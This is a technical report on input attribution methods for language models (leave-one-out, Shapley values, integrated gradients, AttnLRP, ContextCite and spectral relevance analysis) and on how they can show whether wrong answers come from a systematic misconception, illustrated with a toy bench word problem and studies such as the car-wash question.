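# Using input attribution to diagnose systematic misconceptions in model answers

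## What is a systematic misconception, and what can input attribution say about it?

Input attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number that represents its contribution to that output. For a language model, the input is a prompt, and the output being explained is usually one word or digit of the answer. Researchers can use these numbers to find out whether many wrong answers come from the same systematic misconception. A systematic misconception is a false rule that the model behaves as if it followed, and that predicts wrong answers on a describable class of inputs.

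Suppose a model is asked "Five people sit on the left bench and three on the right bench. How many people are there in total?" and answers 2 because it subtracts when it sees "left". Subtracting would work much of the time in schoolbook problems, where "left" often means "remaining".

Strong recent models rarely get problems this simple wrong. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review that also tested five models, found them excellent at problems that need only plain arithmetic on the given numbers, but they still made errors on problems that require thinking about the real situation. Older solvers were more like the invented one. *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (2021) reported that models could answer nearly 64% of the problems in one collection and 78% in another without seeing the question. *Mapping to Declarative Knowledge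 for Word Problem Solving* (2017) points to one way such shortcuts arise. In the datasets of the time, the verb "give" appeared only in subtraction problems, so a solver that had learned "give means subtract" would have made no errors on that data by following the rule.

### Slips, recurring errors and misconceptions

One wrong answer reveals very little, because chat systems usually choose their words partly at random. A model that answers 2 once and 8 on the next nine tries has made a slip. If it answers 2 every time, it is repeating an error, but the repetition alone doesn't show why. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), a study of errors that language models repeat when sampled again, suggests misconceptions common in the training data or biases from supervised training as possible causes, but doesn't establish either.

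A misconception is a recurring error that follows a rule, an idea that comes from research on children's arithmetic. In *Repair Theory* (1980), Brown and VanLehn called a child's errors systematic if some procedure would produce the same wrong answers. Their group had analysed the work of thousands of pupils and catalogued the faulty subtraction procedures, which they called bugs. Saying that a pupil "has" a bug meant predicting which problems the pupil would get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers. They accepted a bug only if it generated the pupil's answers to an entire test, which made coincidence unlikely.

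*MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) turns 101 documented student misconceptions into programs that can be run on new problems. For example, a student might evaluate √(x² + 25) at x = 8 by splitting the root across the sum, which gives 8 + 5 = 13. If someone walks 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north, the same procedure gives a straight-line distance of 11 blocks from the start, while the true distance is about 8.5.

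The distinction between systematic and random errors matters in practice. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) explains that a single fix can resolve many systematic errors at once, while random errors have no common cause, and adding special cases for them makes the system worse elsewhere.

### What a diagnosis claims

Diagnosing a misconception in a model means making three claims:

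- The error recurs on a class of inputs that someone can describe in advance. In the invented case, these are addition problems in which "left" names a location.
- The error depends on a named cue, the part of the input that triggers it. Here the cue is the word "left".
- The implied rule predicts new errors. "Seven coats hang on the left rail and four on the right rail. How many are there in total?" should produce 3. The same question about a red rail and a blue rail should produce 11.

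A diagnosis can correctly identify a class of problems that a model gets wrong but misidentify the cue that triggers the errors. For example, it might blame particular place names when the model fails on every addition problem that mentions two places, whatever their names. Input attribution bears most directly on the cue. Testing whether the error recurs and whether the diagnosis predicts the model's answers to new problems takes more prompts, and a trustworthy diagnosis has to pass tests of all three.

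The closest real counterpart is a question that spread on social media in February 2026, which asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most models answered that you should walk, even though the car has to be at the car wash. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, preferred each answer. Six of the models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question.

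Their evidence covers each part of a diagnosis. On a wider set of 142 prompts with unstated constraints, 14 models averaged 61.5% when some object had to be at the destination, against roughly 82–93% for the other kinds of constraint, so the failures fall into a class that can be described. When the researchers masked, neutralised or contradicted the distance, every open-weight model moved towards driving, while changes to the stated goal had smaller and inconsistent effects. This suggests that the distance is the cue, though the size of the contrast depended heavily on the replacement text. When they varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, the preference for walking faded along much the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking a short way is sensible. The six failing models switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

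So "walk if it is near" is more a tendency than a strict rule, and the need for the car offsets it by a roughly constant amount. Brown and VanLehn's standard of predicting every digit looks too strict for this kind of behaviour. For language models, a reasonable diagnosis will often predict how the frequency of errors changes with the strength of the cue.

Correct answers can also mislead. A model that says "drive" may have taken the car into account, or it may just favour driving. Li and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by pairing each scenario with a near-copy in which the constraint no longer applied. Across 100 pairs, ten models chose the action the constraint would have required in 12–39% of the near-copy trials, compared with about 10% for human raters. Similarly, a model that always adds would answer the bench question correctly without understanding it.

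### Does a misconception require a belief?

In this report, a model has a "misconception" when its answers on a given set of inputs match those of a false rule. The term describes only the model's behaviour, although the word suggests a mistaken belief. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) compares such language to saying "my phone thinks we're in the car park", which is harmless as long as everyone understands it as shorthand. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes conditions that an internal representation must meet to count as a belief, and leaves open whether any representation in a language model meets them.

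A teacher can infer a lot from one mistake because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, found that this inference fails for models. Seven models defined concepts from literature, game theory and psychology correctly 94.2% of the time. Yet after giving a correct definition, they failed about 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce or edit an example of the concept. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and then wrote lines that did not rhyme. The models in that study are now old, but a rule that would explain a person's error still may not apply to a model's next answer, so somebody has to check whether it does.

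### From a prompt to a heatmap

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It generates text by next-token prediction. Given the tokens so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities, and the system picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

In the bench example, the model makes the error when it writes the digit. Suppose "2" has a logit of 6.0 and "8" a logit of 4.5. The difference of 1.5 makes "2" about 4.5 times as probable as "8" (e to the power 1.5). This difference, the wrong answer's logit minus the right one's, is the contrastive target, the quantity to be explained. Much of the prompt's effect is to make some digit likely at this point, which raises both logits. Subtracting one logit from the other cancels that shared increase and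 leaves the part of the prompt's effect that favours "2" over "8".

An attribution method divides the contrastive target among the prompt's tokens, and methods differ in how they calculate each token's share. A heatmap shows the prompt with each token coloured by its score. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) colours tokens red if they push the model towards the wrong answer and blue if they push it towards the right one. A heatmap of the bench question might show "left" in deep red and "total" in pale blue.

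In one real case, a prompt asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, wrote a comma where " and" would have followed the instruction. The word "commas" was not blue in its heatmap, meaning that the prohibition contributed nothing against the comma. The word was clearly blue in the larger Qwen3-4B's heatmap for the same choice. This is a good clue about the error on this prompt, but it doesn't yet show that the small model overlooks prohibitions in general, since a heatmap explains one choice at one point in one text.

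### Faithful and plausible explanations

A heatmap with "left" in bright red looks convincing, but it may misrepresent the model. In the usual terms, set out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction that someone will reoffend.

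They illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when they saw highlighted commas, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. A heatmap can therefore be useful to people without accurately describing the model.

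Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can't establish whether an explanation is faithful either, because people who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. They treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more, which researchers can test, for example, by erasing the highlighted words and checking whether the output changes. They don't expect any method to be faithful on every input, so they ask how faithful it is for a given model, task or kind of input. The problem was still open six years later, when *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) noted that researchers assess faithfulness through proxies with different assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

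For the bench question, a human reader would come up with the explanation "the model subtracts because of 'left'" without seeing a heatmap. Agreement with that explanation makes a heatmap more plausible but no more faithful to the model's computation.

### Sorting errors by type

A different way to study failures is to sort wrong answers into categories. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, automated this with a language model. For each failure, the analyst model receives the question, the wrong answer and, where available, a reference answer and correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution requires, finds the first major error and gives it a short label. Further passes group the labels into categories and assign each error to one.

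The method produced 17 categories of error when applied to about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. The most common was leaving out a required element, at 15.6% of errors, followed by misinterpreting the specification at 11.5%. Logical reasoning errors made up 9.1% and computation errors 8.5%. Models often fail a benchmark for reasons other than lacking the skill it targets. On three demanding reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning.

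Ashury-Tahan and colleagues describe ErrorMap as showing why models fail. It does in one sense, since "misread the specification" is more informative than "wrong". But the method uses only the text of questions and answers, and its categories name the skill that failed, not the words that triggered the failure. The bench answer could be classed as a computation error, a specification misinterpretation or a logical reasoning error, and none of those labels mentions "left". The team acknowledges that a single mistake may reflect several underlying issues. A second language model accepted about 91% of the individual analyses, but when the team reworded the analyst model's instructions and compared 100 of the resulting labels by hand, a quarter named a different error.

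Attribution is meant to fill this gap by identifying which part of the input caused the failure. If sorting turns up a group of similar-looking failures, attribution can help check whether they share a trigger.

### One wrong answer, several causes

Similar failures can have different causes. Tan and colleagues list three that can look the same from behaviour alone: the model gives too little weight to relevant words, it gives too much weight to irrelevant ones, or there is a problem in its internal representations. Any of these could produce a wrong answer to the bench question.

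If "in total" has too little influence on the answer, the model should also fail on addition problems that never mention "left". If "left" has too much influence, the failures should occur in problems that contain that word, and changing "left bench" to "first bench" should fix them. If the model interprets every word correctly but miscalculates, rewording should make little difference, and the wrong answers needn't equal the difference between the two numbers. The model's answer of 2 is exactly 5 minus 3, which is some evidence against a miscalculated sum.

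A heatmap can help distinguish an underweighted word from an overweighted one, but calling a word underweighted requires some idea of how much it should have counted. Tan and colleagues were able to compare a small model with a larger one that made the right choice. Without such a reference, readers rely on their own expectations and are again judging whether the heatmap looks plausible.

An error that arises after the model has read the problem is harder to trace to the input. In one of their mathematics cases, Qwen3-0.6B had correctly written that 1.0175 to the 20th power is approximately 1.4 and then chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. No word in the problem obviously caused the error. They suggest that explaining it may require tracing the power computation through individual neurons.

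Models can also fail at this later stage on practical questions like the car wash. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 requests that were impossible to fulfil but full of numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. The best model avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. The team had selected items that made models fail, so this figure doesn't estimate everyday error rates. Models failed more often when requests contained more distracting numbers, which looks like overweighting. But in 44% of all items, one model, GLM-5.1, recognised that the request was impossible and carried on anyway, so missing the problem can't explain those failures.

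In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) studied two open-weight models using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. They trained it to tell prompts where a hidden constraint applied from near-copies where it did not. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B, so information about the constraint was present in both. Li et al. then copied the internal state from a prompt that stated the constraint into a run where the constraint was only implied. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer over the shortcut by roughly 600. In GPT-OSS-20B, even this clearer signal about the constraint had almost no effect on the answer, so the same kind of wrong answer had a different internal cause in each model.

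## How is an answer divided into contributions from the words of the prompt?

Dividing an answer among the words of a prompt first requires expressing the answer as a single number. For the bench question, that number could be the probability of "2", the logit of "2", or the logit of "2" minus the logit of "8", which is called the contrastive target. The choice matters because words that explain one of these numbers may contribute little to another.

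### Choosing what to explain

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, illustrate this with the text "Can you stop the dog from", which the early language model GPT-2 continued with "barking". Methods that explain "barking" on its own tend to give the highest score to the word just before it, "from". That word explains why the next verb ends in "-ing", but not why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking". When they asked why the model preferred "barking" to "crying", "dog" scored highest, while "stop" scored highest for the comparison with "walking".

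The arithmetic behind this is short. A language model's last layer produces a list of numbers, h, and every token t in the vocabulary has its own list, u(t). The token's logit is the product h · u(t), so the contrastive target is

h · (u(wrong) − u(right)).

Anything in h that raises both logits equally, such as a component that favors digits in general, adds nothing to this product. The probability of "2" alone is harder to interpret because it also falls when a third token, such as "There", becomes more likely.

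Yin and Neubig tested contrastive scores on 12 grammatical patterns in which the deciding word can be identified by a rule. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" is the reason to prefer "themselves" to "herself". In GPT-2 and a similar model, contrastive scores matched the deciding words better overall than plain scores, which did not always do better than random numbers. The advantage tended to be larger when the deciding word was further from the prediction. However, a model could choose the right pronoun in a way that grammatical rules don't describe, so the test measures agreement with grammar more than faithfulness to the model.

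A contrastive target also requires a right answer to contrast with, and many real failures don't provide one. Tan and colleagues looked for the first token where a model went wrong, and accepted an alternative only if substituting it put the model back on a correct path. They also required a logit difference above 1, because lower numerical precision can shift logits by up to about 0.5. Only 17–41% of failures, depending on the benchmark, gave them a usable pair.

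When no single token decides the answer, a researcher can explain a whole passage. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens already written. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this for complete responses and for single statements within them. The paper warns that in a response such as "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old.", the age follows from the sentence before it, so attributing the age to the prompt may show no contribution, even if the prompt supplied the birth year. Similarly, if a model writes "5 − 3" before answering 2, the token to explain is the minus sign.

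### Removing one part at a time

The methods are easiest to compare on a model simple enough to write down. Let A, B and C stand for "left", "how many" and "in total" in the bench question. Each equals 1 when the phrase is in the prompt and 0 when it isn't, and the rest of the prompt stays the same. Suppose the contrastive target is

4AB − C.

In this invented model, "left" pushes towards subtraction only when the prompt also contains "how many", and "in total" pushes weakly towards addition. The full prompt scores 4 − 1 = 3, so "2" is about 20 times as probable as "8".

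Leave-one-out ablation removes one part, runs the model again and records the change:

score of part i = f(full prompt) − f(prompt without i).

Without "left", the target drops from 3 to −1 and "8" becomes the more likely digit, so "left" scores 4. Removing "how many" has the same effect, so it also scores 4. Removing "in total" raises the target to 4, so that phrase scores −1. The three scores add up to 7, although there were only 3 points to explain, because the 4-point increase requires both "left" and "how many", and leave-one-out counts it once for each.

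The method takes one run for the full prompt and one for each part, or 21 runs for the 20 words of the bench question. For a question about a long document, the cost can far exceed that of producing the answer. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combined several ways of reducing it:

- **Reusing earlier work.** A language model processes text from left to right, so removing a sentence doesn't affect the calculations for anything before it. Storing those calculations should halve the work in theory, and made it about 1.6 times faster in practice.
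- **Searching from large to small.** The program removes whole paragraphs first, keeps the few that matter most and then tests only their sentences. For Llama 3.1 70B, the effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' separate scores.
- **Using a smaller model.** A small model from the same family scores the large model's response. Its leave-one-out scores correlated with the 70-billion-parameter model's at 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 for a 1-billion-parameter one. The large model can then rescore the most promising parts.

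Together these made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster in some settings. However, the correlations come from ordinary question answering, not from the errors that a diagnosis examines. In the earlier example of the forbidden comma, Qwen3-0.6B ignored the word "commas" and Qwen3-4B did not, so the smaller model's scores would have misrepresented how the larger one used that word. The search through paragraphs can also miss a cue that appears in two places, since removing either copy alone may change nothing.

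### Sharing out the total

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit among the people who earned it. To apply them to a prompt, imagine adding the parts one by one in some order and crediting each part with the change it causes on arrival. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Written as a formula, it is

φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [f(S with i) − f(S)],

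where n is the number of parts and the sum runs over every set S of parts that leaves out i.

The three phrases can be added in six orders. In three of them, "left" comes after "how many" and adds 4. In the other three, it comes before "how many" and adds nothing, so its average is 2. By the same reasoning, "how many" also gets 2. "In total" always subtracts 1. The values add up to 3, the difference between the scores of the full prompt (3) and the prompt without any of the three phrases (0).

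Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values measure different things. The leave-one-out score of 4 is the effect of deleting only "left", which is what someone trying to fix the prompt wants to know. The Shapley value of 2 is a fair share of the total, and no single deletion changes the target by 2. Someone who mistook it for the effect of deleting "left" would expect the target to fall to 1 and the model to keep answering 2. Adding up leave-one-out scores causes the opposite mistake, because the sum implies that deleting both "left" and "how many" would lower the target by 8, to −5. The target would actually fall by 4, to −1, which in this case matches the sum of the two Shapley values.

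Both methods give "left" and "how many" equal scores, so calling "left" the cue would require further evidence, such as correct answers to other "how many" questions. Shapley values also can't show that the two phrases work as a pair, because a model with the target 2A + 2B − C, where the phrases contribute separately, would have the same values. That model's leave-one-out scores would also be 2, 2 and −1, which add up to 3. The original model's leave-one-out scores add up to 7, and the difference is a sign of an interaction. Interaction methods score groups of phrases directly.

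The main drawback of Shapley values is the amount of computation they require. An exact calculation for the 20 words of the bench question needs 2²⁰ versions of the prompt, just over a million. Sampling random orders gives an estimate, but each order takes about one run per word, so 100 orders would take some 2,000 runs. Many of the partial prompts would also be incoherent. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan speculated in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) that inputs unlike anything in a model's training data could distort the scores.

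### Following the gradient

Researchers who have the model's weights don't need to rerun the prompt for every word. A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers it can calculate with. The gradient measures how quickly the target would change if those numbers changed slightly, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the tokens. Gradient times input multiplies each number in a token's embedding by its gradient and adds up the products:

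score of token i = gradient(i) · embedding(i).

If A, B and C stand in for the embeddings, the gradient for "left" is 4B, which equals 4 at the full prompt. The scores are 4, 4 and −1, the same as for leave-one-out. The two methods agree because the target is linear in each variable when the others are held fixed, which is rarely true of real networks.

Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives the input no credit, even though the output would have been 0 if the input had been 0. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Gradients are unreliable there because they describe the function only close to the actual input.

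Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, addresses this by collecting gradients along a path. The researcher picks a baseline x′, an uninformative input that for text can be a set of embeddings filled with zeros. The program moves from the baseline to the real input x in a straight line, averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

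IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the flat-function example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives the input a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. If the approximate scores don't add up to the expected total, the steps were too coarse.

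For the bench question, all three variables rise together from 0 to 1. At a fraction α of the way, the gradient for "left" is 4α, which averages 2 over the path. The scores are 2, 2 and −1, the same as the Shapley values.

The two methods sometimes give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

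### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the target at the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this until it reaches the prompt. In the basic rule, each input to a unit receives a share in proportion to what it contributed:

R(i) = Σⱼ (wⱼᵢxᵢ / zⱼ) × R(j),

where wⱼᵢxᵢ is what input i added to unit j, and zⱼ is the unit's total. If a unit carries 2 points of relevance and its inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its value, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. Ideally nothing gets lost between layers, so the scores for the prompt add up to the target.

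Attention, the step in which a transformer gathers information from other tokens, complicates this division. It multiplies each token's weight by the information the token carries, and both depend on the prompt. Ali and colleagues treated the weights as fixed and assigned all the relevance to the information.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead splits the relevance equally between the two factors. For a single product, this matches the Shapley values with a baseline of zero. In the bench example, LRP with this rule divides the 4 points of the product AB into 2 and 2, giving scores of 2, 2 and −1.

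AttnLRP also traces how the model calculated the attention weights. The formula for the weights produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of the result doesn't come from the prompt. AttnLRP excludes that part and some approximation error from its scores, so the scores may not add up exactly to the target. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier LRP methods for transformers also failed to account for some of the target because they ignored the part of the network that encodes word order.

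AttnLRP takes about as long as one ordinary backward pass, and this speed is the main reason to use it on long prompts. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) expresses it compactly as the input times a gradient, calculated with modified rules for certain layers.

Achtibat and colleagues tested their method, AttnLRP, by replacing words in order of their scores and measuring how the model's confidence changed. If the scores are good, confidence should change a lot when high-scoring words are replaced and hardly at all when low-scoring words are. For next-word prediction by Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia text, AttnLRP scored 10.93 on their measure, integrated gradients 4.05, gradient times input 0.18 and random scores −0.07. The version of LRP with fixed attention weights scored 7.85, behind AttnLRP and one method not based on LRP.

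*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a different ranking, based on comparing LRP scores with leave-one-out scores. In BERT, an older model trained here to classify reviews, the version of LRP with fixed attention weights agreed with leave-one-out more closely than AttnLRP did.

They also proved that AttnLRP's scores can depend on how a network groups its calculations. For example, a network could compute 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 in different orders. If it multiplies 2 by 3 first, equal splitting gives 12 points to the 4 and 6 each to the 2 and the 3. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12 points and the others get 6 each. Leave-one-out gives each number a score of 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. Two models that give identical answers to every prompt could therefore have different AttnLRP heatmaps.

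### Fitting a formula to random deletions

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, makes many copies of the context (the material supplied alongside the question) and keeps or drops each sentence at random with equal probability. For each copy, it calculates p, the probability that the model would give its original response. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts log(p / (1 − p)) from which sentences are present, and uses each sentence's weight as its score. Predicting log(p / (1 − p)) instead of p helps because a weighted sum can fall outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability.

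The fit uses LASSO, a kind of regression that pushes small weights to exactly zero. This suits long documents, where a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random copies were enough to score a context of 98 sentences. The number of copies needed grows mainly with the number of sentences that matter, and only slowly with the length of the document. With 32 copies, attribution takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the response, and scoring more statements from the same response adds little.

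In tests with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, 32 copies were enough to match or beat leave-one-out, attention weights and gradient size at finding sentences whose removal made the response less likely. Kernel SHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, uses the same kind of regression but counts some copies more heavily than others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that equal weighting picked out more influential sentences, especially with few copies.

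A weighted sum can't represent two parts that work only as a pair. Suppose a researcher tries all eight combinations of the bench phrases and fits an ordinary regression without the LASSO penalty. The best formula is −1 + 2A + 2B − C, so the weights are again 2, 2 and −1. But the formula is off by 1 point on every combination, including the full prompt, where it predicts 2 instead of 3. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest checking the fit on copies that the regression has not used, which would reveal this kind of error. They expect the method to struggle when several sentences contain the same information, because the response changes only after all of them are removed.

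### Which methods work on closed models?

Gradient times input, integrated gradients and AttnLRP need the model's weights, so outsiders can't run them on a model offered only as an online service. The other methods need only the model's output probabilities for altered prompts. The table lists these requirements and the scores for the bench question, where n is the number of parts.

| Method | Cost | Access | "left" | "how many" | "in total" | Sum |
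|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 runs | Probabilities | 4 | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| Shapley values | 2ⁿ runs, or fewer with sampling | Probabilities | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | One forward and one backward pass | Weights | 4 | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 20–300 gradient calculations | Weights | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| AttnLRP | About one forward and one backward pass | Weights | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
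| ContextCite (no LASSO penalty) | 32 runs or more | Probabilities | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |

Even probabilities can be hard to get. ContextCite and AttriBoT need the probability of a fixed response under each altered prompt, which a service that returns only newly generated text doesn't provide. The probabilities are easier to get for a one-digit answer. If the service lists the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and both "2" and "8" are among them, the contrastive target is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

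If the service returns only text, a researcher can ask the same question many times and count the answers. At a target of 3, the model would answer 2 in about 95 of every 100 runs that end in either digit. With "left" removed, it would do so in about 27. Counting can therefore detect a strong cue, but weak effects would take many more runs, and the researcher has to repeat the count for every altered prompt.

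An open model can also score the closed model's response, since AttriBoT's smaller models need only the text of that response. However, Liu and colleagues tested this only within model families, and the scores describe the open model's behaviour.

### Choices that change the scores

The choice of baseline can change how much of the answer is attributed to each word. The integrated-gradients score of 2 for "left" came from a baseline without any of the three phrases. If the baseline keeps "how many" and leaves out the other two, "left" scores 4, "how many" scores 0 and "in total" still scores −1. Both sets of scores add up to 3. The new baseline is closer to an ordinary question, so the scores show the effect of adding "left" to such a question. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose own output is near zero, so that readers can treat the scores as a division of the answer itself.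 Both baselines have near-zero output here, so this recommendation doesn't determine which to use.

Ablation raises a similar problem, because there are several ways to remove a word. Yin and Neubig replaced the word's embedding with zeros, which keeps its place in the sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted the text, which can change the meaning of what remains. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John. A placeholder keeps the surrounding text apart but may itself be unusual enough to affect the answer. In the car-wash experiments, the size of the effect depended heavily on the replacement text. If "left" scores highly when a blank replaces it but not when "first" does, the model may be reacting to the blank.

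The size of the parts matters too. Sentences work well for finding the relevant passage in a document, but in the bench question the word "left" shares a sentence with both numbers, so deleting that sentence would remove the whole problem. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied ContextCite to single words, its scores predicted the effects of deletions less well than they did for sentences. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. Researchers also can't calculate a phrase's leave-one-out score from the scores of its words. If "left" and "how many" counted as one part, its score would be 4, although the separate scores add up to 8.

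Chat systems wrap each prompt in special tokens that mark where the text begins and whose turn it is. These tokens can get large scores even though they contain none of the question's content. One likely reason is that plain scores can peak on the token just before the prediction, as they did in Yin and Neubig's example. For the first word of a chat answer, that token is usually part of the marker that opens the model's turn. A contrastive target reduces the problem because such a marker should raise "2" and "8" about equally.

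Leaving special tokens out of a heatmap makes the other colours easier to read, but the visible scores may no longer add up to the target. Suppose special tokens account for 2 of the 3 points in a bench heatmap. If the colour scale stretches to fit the remaining scores, "left" can appear bright red while accounting for very little of the error.

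## How do many attributions become evidence of one recurring error?

A heatmap explains one choice in one text, so showing that an error recurs requires many heatmaps of comparable choices and a way to combine them. Tan and colleagues located the first wrong token in each failure by majority vote among language models given the same instructions. The choice is simpler in the bench example. Suppose a model has failed 50 addition problems, and a researcher computes a heatmap for each with the same contrastive target, the logit of the two numbers' difference minus the logit of their sum.

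The researcher can then count which words rank highest, add up the scores of words or larger parts of the prompt, or group similar heatmaps. Any of these methods can show a pattern even if the failures have no common cause.

### Counting and adding up

The simplest method is to count how often each word has the highest score. If "left" ranks first in 20 of the 50 heatmaps, it becomes a candidate cue. But a word that barely ranks first counts as much as one that accounts for nearly the whole error, and a word that always ranks second is never counted. If a model makes the error only when "left" and "how many" appear together, the count could miss one of them.

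Adding up each word's scores takes their size into account but favours common words, since many tiny scores for "the" can add up to a large total. Dividing each total by the number of times the word occurs favours rare words instead, because a word that occurred once and happened to score highly can rank at the top. For long prompts, researchers can add up scores by segment, such as the instructions and the question, though longer segments tend to have higher totals.

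*TAME* (2026) accounts for word frequency by comparing a category's share of the attribution with its share of the text. In an analysis of medical advice with a Llama model, medical terms made up 2.9% of the text but only 0.44% of the attribution carried by the top-scoring 1% of tokens. Words that make advice sound more certain than it should, such as "completely" and "usually", made up 5.3% of the text and 12.9% of that attribution.

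Unpredictable tokens tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68), so the certainty words might have scored highly just because they were hard to predict. To check this, the study sorted the tokens into five bands by predictability. In the Llama model, the certainty words were over-represented in every band, so unpredictability alone doesn't explain their scores.

Averages can also merge different causes. In photographs of ships, a network may rely on the wheelhouse in one picture, the sails in another and the bow in a third, while the average heatmap highlights only the middle of the image. Similarly, if half of the 50 failures come from "left" and half from "gave", both words get moderate averages. The averages would look much the same if every failure involved both words.

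### Grouping whole heatmaps

The ship example comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions. To find this kind of behaviour in image classifiers, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups heatmaps by similarity.

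Their best-known case involves two classifiers that recognised horses about equally well in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) reported in *Analyzing Classifiers* that an older kind of model, the Fisher vector classifier, scored 80.45% and a neural network scored 81.60%. Heatmaps made with LRP showed that the neural network responded to the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier responded mostly to the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. Apparently no one had noticed the tags, although the collection had been used as a benchmark for years.

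Editing out the tag made the classifier miss the horse. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier detected a horse. These edits are much better evidence than the heatmaps because they show that the tag changed the answer.

People found the tag by looking through heatmaps. SpRAy makes the search faster:

1. LRP produces a heatmap for every photograph of a class, such as "horse".
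2. The program shrinks the heatmaps to the same size, here a grid of 20 by 20 cells.
3. It links each heatmap to the few that resemble it most.
4. It calculates how many separate groups the links form.
5. A person looks at examples from each group and works out what they have in common.

The fourth step uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian,

L = D − W,

where W contains the strength of the link between every two heatmaps, and D contains each heatmap's total link strength on its diagonal. The number of zeros among the eigenvalues of L equals the number of groups with no links between them. For example, take four heatmaps, with a link of strength 1 between the first two and another between the last two. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups.

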